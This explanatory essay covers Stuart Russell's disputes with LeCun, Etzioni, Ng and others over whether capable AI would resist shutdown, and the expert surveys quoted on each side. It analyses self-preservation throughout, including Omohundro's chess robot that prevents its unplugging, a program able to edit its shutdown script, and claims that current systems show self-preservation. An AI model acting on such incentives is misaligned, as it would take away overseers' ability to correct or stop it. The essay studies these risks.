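# Stuart Russell's debates with deep learning leaders over whether AI would resist being shut down

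## The shutdown argument and the people who debated it

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since the mid-2010s that a capable machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Several leading figures in deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies current AI, have argued in articles, on stage and on Facebook that he is wrong, or that his point is true but harmless. The dispute bears on how far people can rely on an off switch, which is the first safeguard most people think of.

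Russell wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. More than 1,500 universities use it, according to *Stuart Russell*, a biography from Cambridge's Bennett School. The biography lists him as Distinguished Professor of Computer Science and director of both the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he founded at Berkeley in 2016.

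Russell's most persistent opponent is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks that recognise images. LeCun led AI research at Facebook during the main exchanges and left the company, by then called Meta, at the end of 2025 to start his own. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton, who divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google until he left Google in 2023. Bengio mediated in the 2019 Facebook argument and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs. Andrew Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when he compared fearing superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He has since moved into online teaching and start-up investment. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle until 2022. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist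 at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, co-wrote with LeCun the article that started the 2019 argument.

### Objectives, rewards and the standard model

Suppose a passenger asks a driverless taxi to go to the airport. Getting there is the taxi's objective, meaning what its designers built or trained it to achieve. Designers often write an objective as a number called the reward. For example, the taxi might receive 100 points for arriving and lose 1 point for every minute on the road.

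The usual mathematical model of such a machine is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states (where the taxi is, how heavy the traffic is);
- a set of actions (turn, brake, wait);
- the probability of each next state, for every state and action;
- the reward at each step;
- a discount factor γ, from 0 to 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

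"Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the taxi got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The optimal policy is the one that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. For a short trip γ can be 1. Suppose the back roads always take 30 minutes, while the motorway takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 80 minutes the tenth time. The back roads score 100 − 30 = 70. The motorway averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 minutes and scores 100 − 26 = 74, so the taxi takes the motorway. But the passenger's check-in closes in 40 minutes, and she would much rather lose a few minutes than run a one-in-ten risk of missing her flight. Nobody included the flight in the reward, so missing it doesn't lower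 the score. Value misalignment is this gap between the objective a system pursues and what people want.

Russell uses the name "standard model" for this way of building machines, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine works out the actions that best achieve it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he says it has already gone wrong in social media, where algorithms learned to raise click-through by manipulating what users prefer. He still held this view in an interview reported by the Ukrainian site InternetUA in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (October 2026). He said that the standard model worked well in the laboratory, where a robot could do little except roll about, but that trouble starts when a system can take many more actions and the consequences are real. His proposed replacement, the assistance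 game, leaves the machine uncertain about what people want.

### From Turing's power switch to Russell's coffee

Alan Turing discussed switching off a thinking machine in a radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). He said that such a machine might think better than people do, and that even if people could keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel "greatly humbled". Russell quotes the passage and comments that Turing did not put much faith in the switch. The words "even if we could" express some doubt, but Turing describes humiliation and doesn't mention a machine resisting anything.

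Fifty-seven years later, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a machine might resist. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) identified several "drives" that he expected in advanced AI of any design, and defined them as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is chess. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever its architecture. The robot cannot play chess when it is off, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very low on its own scale of values, and it will act to prevent that. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) uses the same example to answer roboticists who reassure nervous onlookers with "We can always unplug it!"

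All this assumes that real machines will behave like the chess robot. Omohundro defended the assumption with an argument from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards. The expected utility theorem shows that any agent is open to this kind of exploitation unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some consistent scale of preferences. Omohundro argued that a system able to improve itself would find and remove such weaknesses, and so would end up as a maximiser whatever it started as.

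That defence is weaker than it looks. Bostrom (2012), a philosopher on Omohundro's side, points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and may save effort by keeping them. He was writing about beliefs, but the same seems to hold for preferences. If nobody is there to exploit an agent's circular preferences, it has little reason to fix them.

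Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, turned Omohundro's observation into two theses. One, instrumental convergence, is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because a few things, such as staying in existence and gaining resources, help with nearly everything. He argued that an agent whose goal extends into the future can make success more likely if it is still around to act, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival for its own sake. Bostrom hedged this argument more than people usually remember, writing of a "fairly wide range of conditions" and of caring "to some degree". He also noted that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular body, though it would still have reason to protect its goals.

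Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is meant to counter the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would see for itself that its goal was bad. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expresses a version of this hope when he says that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society for its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replies that the machine may understand the problems perfectly well, but avoiding them is not part of its objective, just as improving a self-driving car would not make it start refusing addresses divisible by 17. This is a good reply to Brooks as Russell quotes him, but it doesn't address which goals engineers will actually give machines. Bostrom says explicitly that his thesis is about what is possible, not what is easy to build.

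Russell shortened the argument. In a *Vanity Fair* interview, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces, he said of a robot sent for coffee that "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". He also made the claim stronger by applying it to "any goal whatsoever", where Omohundro had written of almost any simple goal and Bostrom of a wide range of goals. He then concluded that the robot, having a reason to survive, would kill anyone who threatened it on the way to the coffee. A stronger reason can outweigh the reason to survive, so that conclusion needs more premises than the slogan contains.

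### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four:

1. Goal premise: the system chooses real-world actions by how well they serve an objective.
2. Shutdown premise: shutdown would make success at that objective less likely.
3. Means premise: the system can see this, and can prevent shutdown at a cost smaller than the gain.
4. Safeguard premise: nothing its designers put in place removes the incentive or blocks the action.

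If all four premises hold, the system will act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one premise, and which one they reject makes a large difference.

Anyone who denies the goal premise is claiming that a particular machine does not pursue goals in the way the argument assumes. For example, a chess program that searches only over moves on the board does not take its power cable into account, because nothing it computes represents the cable. Since the claim is about particular systems, someone has to check it for each new one.

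Denying the shutdown premise requires an objective that shutdown does not harm. Omohundro conceded that such objectives exist, giving "turning yourself off" as an example, but in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he dismissed them as perverse and irrelevant to most real systems. The taxi example suggests he dismissed them too quickly. If the company has a remote stop button, and a stopped taxi collects no further points or penalties, then under the original reward driving on is worth 74 and stopping is worth 0. If the company removes the 100 points for arrival and keeps only the penalty for each minute, driving on scores −26, stopping still scores 0, and the taxi does best if somebody presses the button at once. Penalties per step are a routine way to make an agent quick, so this exception is not unusual. But it does little to rebut the shutdown argument, because a taxi that does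 best by never leaving the rank is no use to the company, which will soon restore the arrival points.

Another objection to the second premise is that some goals can be completed, so a taxi has no reason to stay on once its passenger is at the airport. Bostrom described a possible counterexample. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips might, after making them, keep checking that there are 32 and gathering resources for more checks, as long as checking had no downside for it and no other action scored higher. How much this matters depends on the resources that checking uses, and on most real machines it uses some.

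The means premise is the easiest to deny today for many machines, but denying it achieves the least, because it says only that, for now, the system is too weak or that people and other machines are strong enough to stop it. Russell answers that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. His comparison applies only to a machine that can already outmaneuver people in the real world.

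Denying the remaining premise, the safeguard premise, means accepting that the incentive would exist by default but maintaining that competent designers will deal with it. LeCun's main remedy is a safeguard term, a part of the objective that penalises harmful behaviour. This is consistent with Omohundro's definition of a drive, which already allows for such safeguards. The two sides disagree about how difficult they are to build. Omohundro told his Memphis audience that a capable system treats barriers as problems to solve, although by 2016 he was also writing that he had seen no evidence that giving machines safe goals is extremely hard. A safeguard can also block the action without changing the incentive. In an interview with *TI pioneer*, from ERR Novaator at Estonia's public broadcaster, Russell asks for a safeguard of this kind, a cryptographic stop code that a misbehaving model could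 not crack, disable or delete by copying itself.

### Emotions and dates

None of the four premises involves feelings, yet the most common reply has been that machines will lack them. Russell quotes LeCun as saying that AIs will not have "self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc" unless people build such emotions in, and the psychologist Steven Pinker as saying that stories of robot takeover project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Both may be right about emotions, but the chess robot would still be more likely to achieve its goal if it stayed plugged in. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason. He observed that most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

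Still, those who complain about the misunderstanding are partly to blame for it. Omohundro said that his chess robot would behave like a human sociopath. Russell wrote in 2019 that the machine "is going to have those emotions anyway", as subgoals, though his argument needs only the subgoals. In 2026 he told NDTV, in *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, that current systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct", and said that people know this from observation. Unlike the coffee argument, that claim depends on experimental evidence, and a system could show such behaviour because it had imitated human writing, without having worked out that shutdown would interfere with its goals.

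The premises also contain no date. Ng's remark about Mars is about timing, and a person could agree with him that superintelligence is far off and still accept every step above. Turing thought the danger was real but placed it only "within the next millenium". Timing matters only for the means premise, which becomes true as machines grow more capable. That doesn't require superintelligence, since a fairly ordinary program with permission to edit its shutdown script already has the means, if anything in it makes use of them.

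### What counts as answering an argument

Speakers in this debate are better judged by whether they engage the opposing argument than by how quotable they are. Engaging it means stating it in a form its holder would accept, naming the premise being rejected, and giving a reason for rejecting it. This test doesn't show who is right. It also applies to Russell when he answers his critics' best argument, which is that designers will build in safeguards and correct the ones that fail.

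Both sides argued poorly at first. Etzioni compared people who warn about AI to weavers throwing their shoes into the looms, which explains why someone might be afraid but doesn't dispute any premise of their argument. Russell's objection that this was ad hominem was fair, but in the same article he attributed a major report's doubts about superhuman AI to "tribalism" and called his opponents' views "denial".

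Omohundro, listing the objections he had met, recalled people standing up at his lectures, red in the face, to shout that "economics doesn't describe intelligence". He offered this as an example of how unreasonable the resistance was. But the objection denies the goal premise, and it targets the step where he had used an economic theorem to argue that all advanced systems become maximisers. By his account the objectors gave no reason, yet their objection was closer to the argument's weak point than most of what better-known critics later said.

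## The 2016 survey dispute and the claim that worry is premature

In 2015 each side was listing AI researchers who shared its view. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, pointed out that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted several researchers who played down the danger, including Etzioni, LeCun and Ng. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, listed leading researchers who had raised it. These lists showed only that some experts held each view, and in 2016 Etzioni tried to find out how many did.

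Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He was arguing against Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) relied on surveys of researchers to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. In the subtitle, Etzioni promised the opinion of "the people who should really know".

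### One question for 193 Fellows

Etzioni surveyed Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title given for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reports that the association sent the anonymous survey to 193 Fellows on his behalf in March 2016. He asked them one question, which was when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty Fellows replied (41%).

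| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and, according to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, concluded that 92% of the respondents put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also printed some of their comments. One Fellow wrote "Way, way, way more than 25 years", and another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and was tempted to liken him to Donald Trump.

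The survey is respectable evidence about dates. Eighty senior researchers is a decent number, and 41% is a high response rate for this kind of survey. But each Fellow apparently had to choose one of four answers, so someone who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and someone who saw a 1% chance could both honestly choose "more than 25 years". Anybody planning for the risk would treat those two forecasts very differently.

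### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Russell replied in the same magazine with Allan Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science at Yale. Dafoe was also a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, an affiliation the magazine's byline omits. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell objected mainly that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a survey that asked Fellows when superintelligence would arrive, but not whether it would be a threat.

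Etzioni inferred a lack of danger from the survey's dates by assuming that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so not a threat. Russell was himself a counterexample. He had taken the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reasoning put him among the experts who see no threat, even though he was worried. It did much the same to Bostrom, who had written that the experts he surveyed put too little probability on late arrival dates. Russell's case shows that the inference fails, but not how many of the other 53 Fellows who gave the same answer shared his worry. The complaint was that nobody can know this from Etzioni's data.

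Dafoe and Russell also remarked that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable". The figure is correct (7.5% plus 67.5%), but they were making a debating point, and the word "inevitable" stretches the data in the same way that Etzioni had. A Fellow who thought superintelligence would probably arrive eventually, with a fair chance that it never would, had no better option than "more than 25 years" and so would be counted in the 75%.

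Much of the rest of Allan Dafoe and Russell's reply argued that a distant risk can still be important. Bostrom had said outright that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, we should also ignore climate change. Etzioni had complained that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, and they compared this to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they are forgetting about cheap electricity. To show that experts can be wrong about what is possible, they cited Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, who dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

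Rutherford's mistake shows that an expert can be wrong to rule out a breakthrough, but experts can also expect one too soon. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview, Etzioni recalled that when a program first proved theorems of logic in the 1950s, people thought human-level intelligence must be near. They later had similar hopes for expert systems. These examples don't show how often each kind of mistake happens.

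In their reply, Dafoe and Russell accused Etzioni of ignoring the core argument of Bostrom's book, but they gave that argument only a couple of sentences, about the danger of deploying an optimiser cleverer than the people who wrote its objective. They did not explain why such a machine would resist being switched off, or why people could not correct it. Readers would have learned very little from either side about whether the four premises hold.

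Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, appears beneath the reply. He apologised for quoting the Trump comparison and said he had already apologised to Bostrom by email. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also wrote that all three of them agreed that scientists should assess statements about the risk of AI "based on data", and said that this had been the key point of his article. He did not answer the main charge, since the data he offered were about dates. Nor did he explain why he had asked nothing about danger, or address his misreading of Russell's answer. He put the remaining differences down to "details" and "intricacies", and said that time would tell.

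Etzioni conceded the point about his tone but kept his conclusion. Still, he was not hostile to safety research in general. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* pointed out that in 1994 he had co-written one of the most widely read papers on long-term AI safety, although that paper did not deal with superintelligence.

### The survey behind the reply

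Dafoe and Russell said that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked the right people the right question. They wrote that he had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) report the survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and asked, among other things, how likely five outcomes were, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines able to do most human jobs will someday exist. The last three columns below give the average probabilities for the two bad outcomes.

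| Group | Invited | Replied | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 111 | 72 | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 13% | 18% | 31% |

Only 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied, so "more than half of the respondents" could mean as few as 15 people. Dafoe and Russell gave no number, and readers cannot confirm their claim from the published paper because Müller and Bostrom printed only averages for this question. An average of 21% could result from most people answering 15% or more, but also from 7 people answering 80% and the other 22 answering 2%. In the second case, fewer than a quarter would have reached 15%. Dafoe and Russell may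 well have counted correctly, since Müller and Bostrom put their raw data online and Dafoe and Russell wrote a longer comparison of the two surveys. But they left out that the same 29 people gave good outcomes an average probability of 60%.

The overall figure of 31%, which Müller and Bostrom summarise as "about one in three", needs more caution. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of them organised or hosted, and these people were much gloomier than the two technical groups. People who thought the topic was confused may also have chosen not to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to fill in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by pressing 28 people who had not replied, but got only three more answers, which they admit is too few to say much.

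Dafoe and Russell called Etzioni's survey "inferior". His question deserved that criticism, but his sample was almost three times as large as the group they relied on and had a better response rate. They were right, though, that the two surveys agree about dates. The median answer among the most cited authors was a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2050, and then a 50% chance of superintelligence within another 30 years. Anyone who believed that would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

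### What experts say when someone asks about danger

AI researchers were asked about the dangers of AI decades before 2016. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll that Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, reported in 1973. Among those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the others thought it substantial.

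*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2025 by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey, conducted in October 2023 among 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Asked about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. But 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The median was 5%. The claim in Etzioni's subtitle, that few experts believe AI is a threat, was therefore false at least in 2023.

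Grace and colleagues also asked different random groups three more direct questions about human extinction or an equally permanent loss of power. In the group asked about AI advances in general, 47% gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 51% in the group asked specifically about people failing to control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The gap may be due to chance, or the mention of control may have made the danger easier to imagine. Either way, the percentages are only approximate.

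They also asked about Russell's argument by name. Participants read a summary of his warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The summary described value misalignment, the root of his worry, but not his claim about shutdown. Of those who answered, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. That is close to Etzioni and Ng's view that the problem is real but is one for later. However, rating the work as equally valuable is not the same as calling it premature, and in answer to another question, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

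Researchers were more doubtful about instrumental convergence. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not. 55% believed that people's worries about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Etzioni's one question was about dates, the subject on which answers were least stable. Respondents asked to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task put it about 17 years away. Others, asked for probabilities for fixed years, put it about 34 years away. The combined forecast moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the forecast was 2116. If the wording of a question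 can move a forecast by decades, the number of experts who chose "more than 25 years" is a weak reason for doing nothing.

Grace and colleagues review other surveys with less alarming results. In 2022 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts in the same study gave 3%. In a survey of computational linguists that year, 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war.

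Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why experts disagree by asking 111 of them how well they knew the main ideas and whether they accepted common objections. Of these experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea on which the shutdown argument rests, or had only heard of it. Among academics the figure was 70%. Another 21% of the experts said they knew the concept well or fairly well, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. These figures don't support Field's headline result that only 21% had heard of the concept, since at least 37% had.

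Among respondents, 35% agreed that we can always turn off AIs if they behave badly, while 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced systems. Forty-two percent agreed that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 19% agreed with both of these last two statements. Perhaps they had risks from less advanced systems in mind.

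Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from rejecting its premises. His data give this some support, as people who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation is only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also tested the idea more directly by giving each participant one of four short texts at random, including a piece by Russell. Participants liked Russell's piece best, but none of the texts clearly changed their minds. Only 87 people were left by that stage, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that explaining the argument to sceptics would win them over.

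His sample has other weaknesses. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, and most of the few safety researchers who did came from the fellowship that funded the study. Low response rates are common in such surveys, and Grace's *FAQ* cites a larger survey of researchers with a rate of 4%.

### The case that it is too early

Ng made the famous version of the argument from timing when he said, "Worrying about AI turning evil is a little bit like worrying about overpopulation on ..." This is a poor answer to Russell, whose argument doesn't require AI to be evil or to arrive soon. In Naam's list, Ng instead said that computers were becoming more intelligent but that few people he talked to thought they were on the path to sentience. Russell's argument doesn't require sentience either.

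But a serious argument close to Ng's joke is that early safety work may be wasted. Someone writing population rules for a city on Mars in 2016 would not have known how the colony would grow its food, how many people its domes could hold or who would be in charge, and the settlers would probably have thrown the rules away. AI safety may have been in the same position. Nobody knew what kind of machine would reach human level, and LeCun complained in 2019 that the debate lacked a design to discuss. Early work might have produced safeguards for the wrong machine or solved problems that later research would have made easy.

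Some people who worry about AI have conceded that its risks may be easier to address later. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that researched these risks, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that the technical problems might look "less daunting" after a few more decades of AI research. He added that the world might cooperate as the danger approached, as it did to protect the ozone layer. Some safety work may also get done as AI develops. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that nobody could put driverless cars and AI doctors into general use without first solving limited versions of AI safety, though whether those solutions would work for more capable systems is a separate debate.

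Etzioni told Stanford HAI in 2020 that fears of AI taking over were "distracting us from real concerns", such as unemployment, privacy and fairness. Many researchers seem to have similar priorities. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven possible harms deserved, and false information and the manipulation of public opinion ranked highest. Catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals ranked seventh, and the gradual displacement of people from decisions by systems with the wrong goals ranked tenth. But more than 30% of respondents thought even the lowest-ranked harms deserved substantial or extreme concern, and nobody in this exchange showed that work on one harm takes much away from work on another.

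By this point Etzioni and Russell largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about when to start work. Etzioni told the magazine Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more. Russell also expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years.

### Asteroids and warning signs

Russell answered in his 2019 article for *IEEE Spectrum* that when to start depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long the solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. Muehlhauser had made the same point five years earlier. He expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted work to begin anyway because he thought the work would take several decades.

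Suppose, for example, that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in 20, 40 or 60 years, and that making it safe is equally likely to take 10 or 30 years of work. If work starts today, it finishes too late in only one of the six equally likely combinations, when superintelligence arrives in 20 years and the work takes 30. If work starts in 15 years, superintelligence will then be 5, 25 or 45 years away, and the work finishes too late in three of the six. Waiting therefore triples the risk, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 2. Yet someone with these beliefs would have given the same survey answer as most of Etzioni's Fellows, because they think there is a two-in-three chance that superintelligence is more than 25 years away.

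The asteroid comparison addresses the objection that the risk is too far away, but it is misleading as a response to the objection that we can't do anything useful now. Astronomers who had found an asteroid would know its orbit, approximate size and year of impact, so engineers could start useful work immediately. Ng's side says AI researchers are not in that position.

The example can account for this if we assume that the design of the dangerous machine becomes clear only 15 years before it arrives, and that a year of safety work before then is worth half a year of work afterwards. Starting today then fails in two of the six cases. If the early work is worth nothing, starting today fails in three cases and is no better than waiting until the design is known. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how long the work will take and how much of it can be done in advance, and neither Russell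 nor Ng tried to estimate these.

Russell thinks early work is worthwhile because, in his view, the fault lies in the standard model itself, and researchers can study that fault without knowing which kind of machine will come first. If he is right, ignorance of the design matters much less. He also reworks Ng's comparison, arguing that because people are already spending huge sums on making AI more capable, a better analogy would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there. This is the better of his two analogies, because people need air on Mars whatever the colony looks like.

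Etzioni came back to the question in 2020 with an article proposing warning signs, which he called canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. A critic on LessWrong reprinted it and answered it almost paragraph by paragraph in *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”*. Etzioni's canaries were:

- a program that formulates its own learning problems, instead of relying on people to frame the task and choose the data;
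- self-driving cars that drive as well as people;
- AI doctors that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues;
- an assistant such as Alexa holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

He excluded victories at games such as Go because, he argued, people had done most of the work of setting up the problem. If a canary collapsed, he wrote, "we will have ample time" to design robust off-switches and to decide which lines AI must not cross.

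This is the best thing Etzioni wrote on the subject. It names observations that would change his mind, which Ng's remark does not. It also concedes something about shutdown, because if engineers will need time to design robust off-switches, an ordinary switch is not enough. The weak part is the word "ample". The same article introduces the canaries as signs that superintelligence is "around the corner", and the critic asks how there can be plenty of time left if so. In the worked example, what matters is how long before arrival the warning comes:

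| Plan | Chance that the work finishes too late |
|---|---|
| Start now, all work counts in full | 1 in 6 |
| Start now, work before the design is known counts half | 1 in 3 |
| Start now, work before the design is known counts for nothing | 1 in 2 |
| Wait for a warning 30 years before arrival | 1 in 6 |
| Wait for a warning 15 years before arrival | 1 in 2 |
| Wait for a warning 5 years before arrival | certain |

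Waiting for a canary is as safe as starting now only if the canary gives at least as much warning as the longest time the work might take. Etzioni estimated neither the warning time nor the length of the work. The table also leaves out a drawback of waiting. Not knowing the design is a reason to start if, as a commenter on the LessWrong reply argues, an important use of early work is to find out which lines of research lead to machines that people can control. The commenter adds that this is worth knowing only while there is still a choice between them.

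At least one of Etzioni's canaries has since died. In October 2020 he said that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was "resoundingly" unable to understand even one sentence as richly as a ten-year-old. Two years later, OpenAI's ChatGPT could hold a substantive conversation on almost any topic. Etzioni had written that Ng would be "entirely correct" until the canaries started dying, so by his own rule the time to work on off-switches has come. He could answer that conversation was a poor signal, as he had already said of Go. But warning signs are of little use if people can discard them after they appear. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose a more careful way to choose them, in which experts map which advances lead to which others before choosing the milestones to watch.

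Etzioni also compares Bostrom's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. This is an odd objection from Etzioni, because three-quarters of his own respondents expected superintelligence to arrive. It would be a good objection to a case that rested on a tiny probability of an infinite loss.

### Russell's list of bad arguments

In his 2019 article, adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, Russell mostly lists things people say to dismiss the risk and replies to them. The article has shaped how many readers see his opponents, so it matters whether he chose their best arguments.

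Some of the arguments Russell reports against worrying about AI are indefensible. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so there is nothing to fear from superhuman AI. Another is that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none ever will. A third is that nothing physical can be infinite, including intelligence. Russell says these arguments "hardly merit refutation" and come from well-known AI researchers, but he doesn't name the researchers, so nobody can check whether they meant what he reports.

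Russell does better with some named opponents. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so Kelly would have to say that people are not smarter than chimpanzees, which would be "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees. He states Kelly's argument fairly and shows that it offers no protection even if it is true. He treats Rodney Brooks similarly.

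Russell's argument is weaker when he discusses a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, which said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". He writes that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. That may be true of statements made under their own names, but a quarter of the Fellows in Etzioni's survey, which Russell had taken and written about, had answered "never". At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 41% of those polled said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, according to figures that Müller and Bostrom obtained. So Russell had less reason than he suggests to treat the claim as a sudden change of mind or to attribute it to tribalism.

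Russell chose badly among Etzioni's arguments. He quotes Etzioni twice, once comparing the fear of AI to the weavers' fear of looms and once complaining that pessimists ignore the benefits. He rebuts both easily. Against the second, he uses the nuclear engineers again and adds that accidents such as Chernobyl destroyed many of nuclear power's benefits, so anyone who wants the benefits of AI should want the risks dealt with. That is a good reply to a weak argument, but Etzioni had made a stronger one, which was already in Naam's list in 2015. He said that the dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", and that being clever and having a will of one's own are entirely different things.

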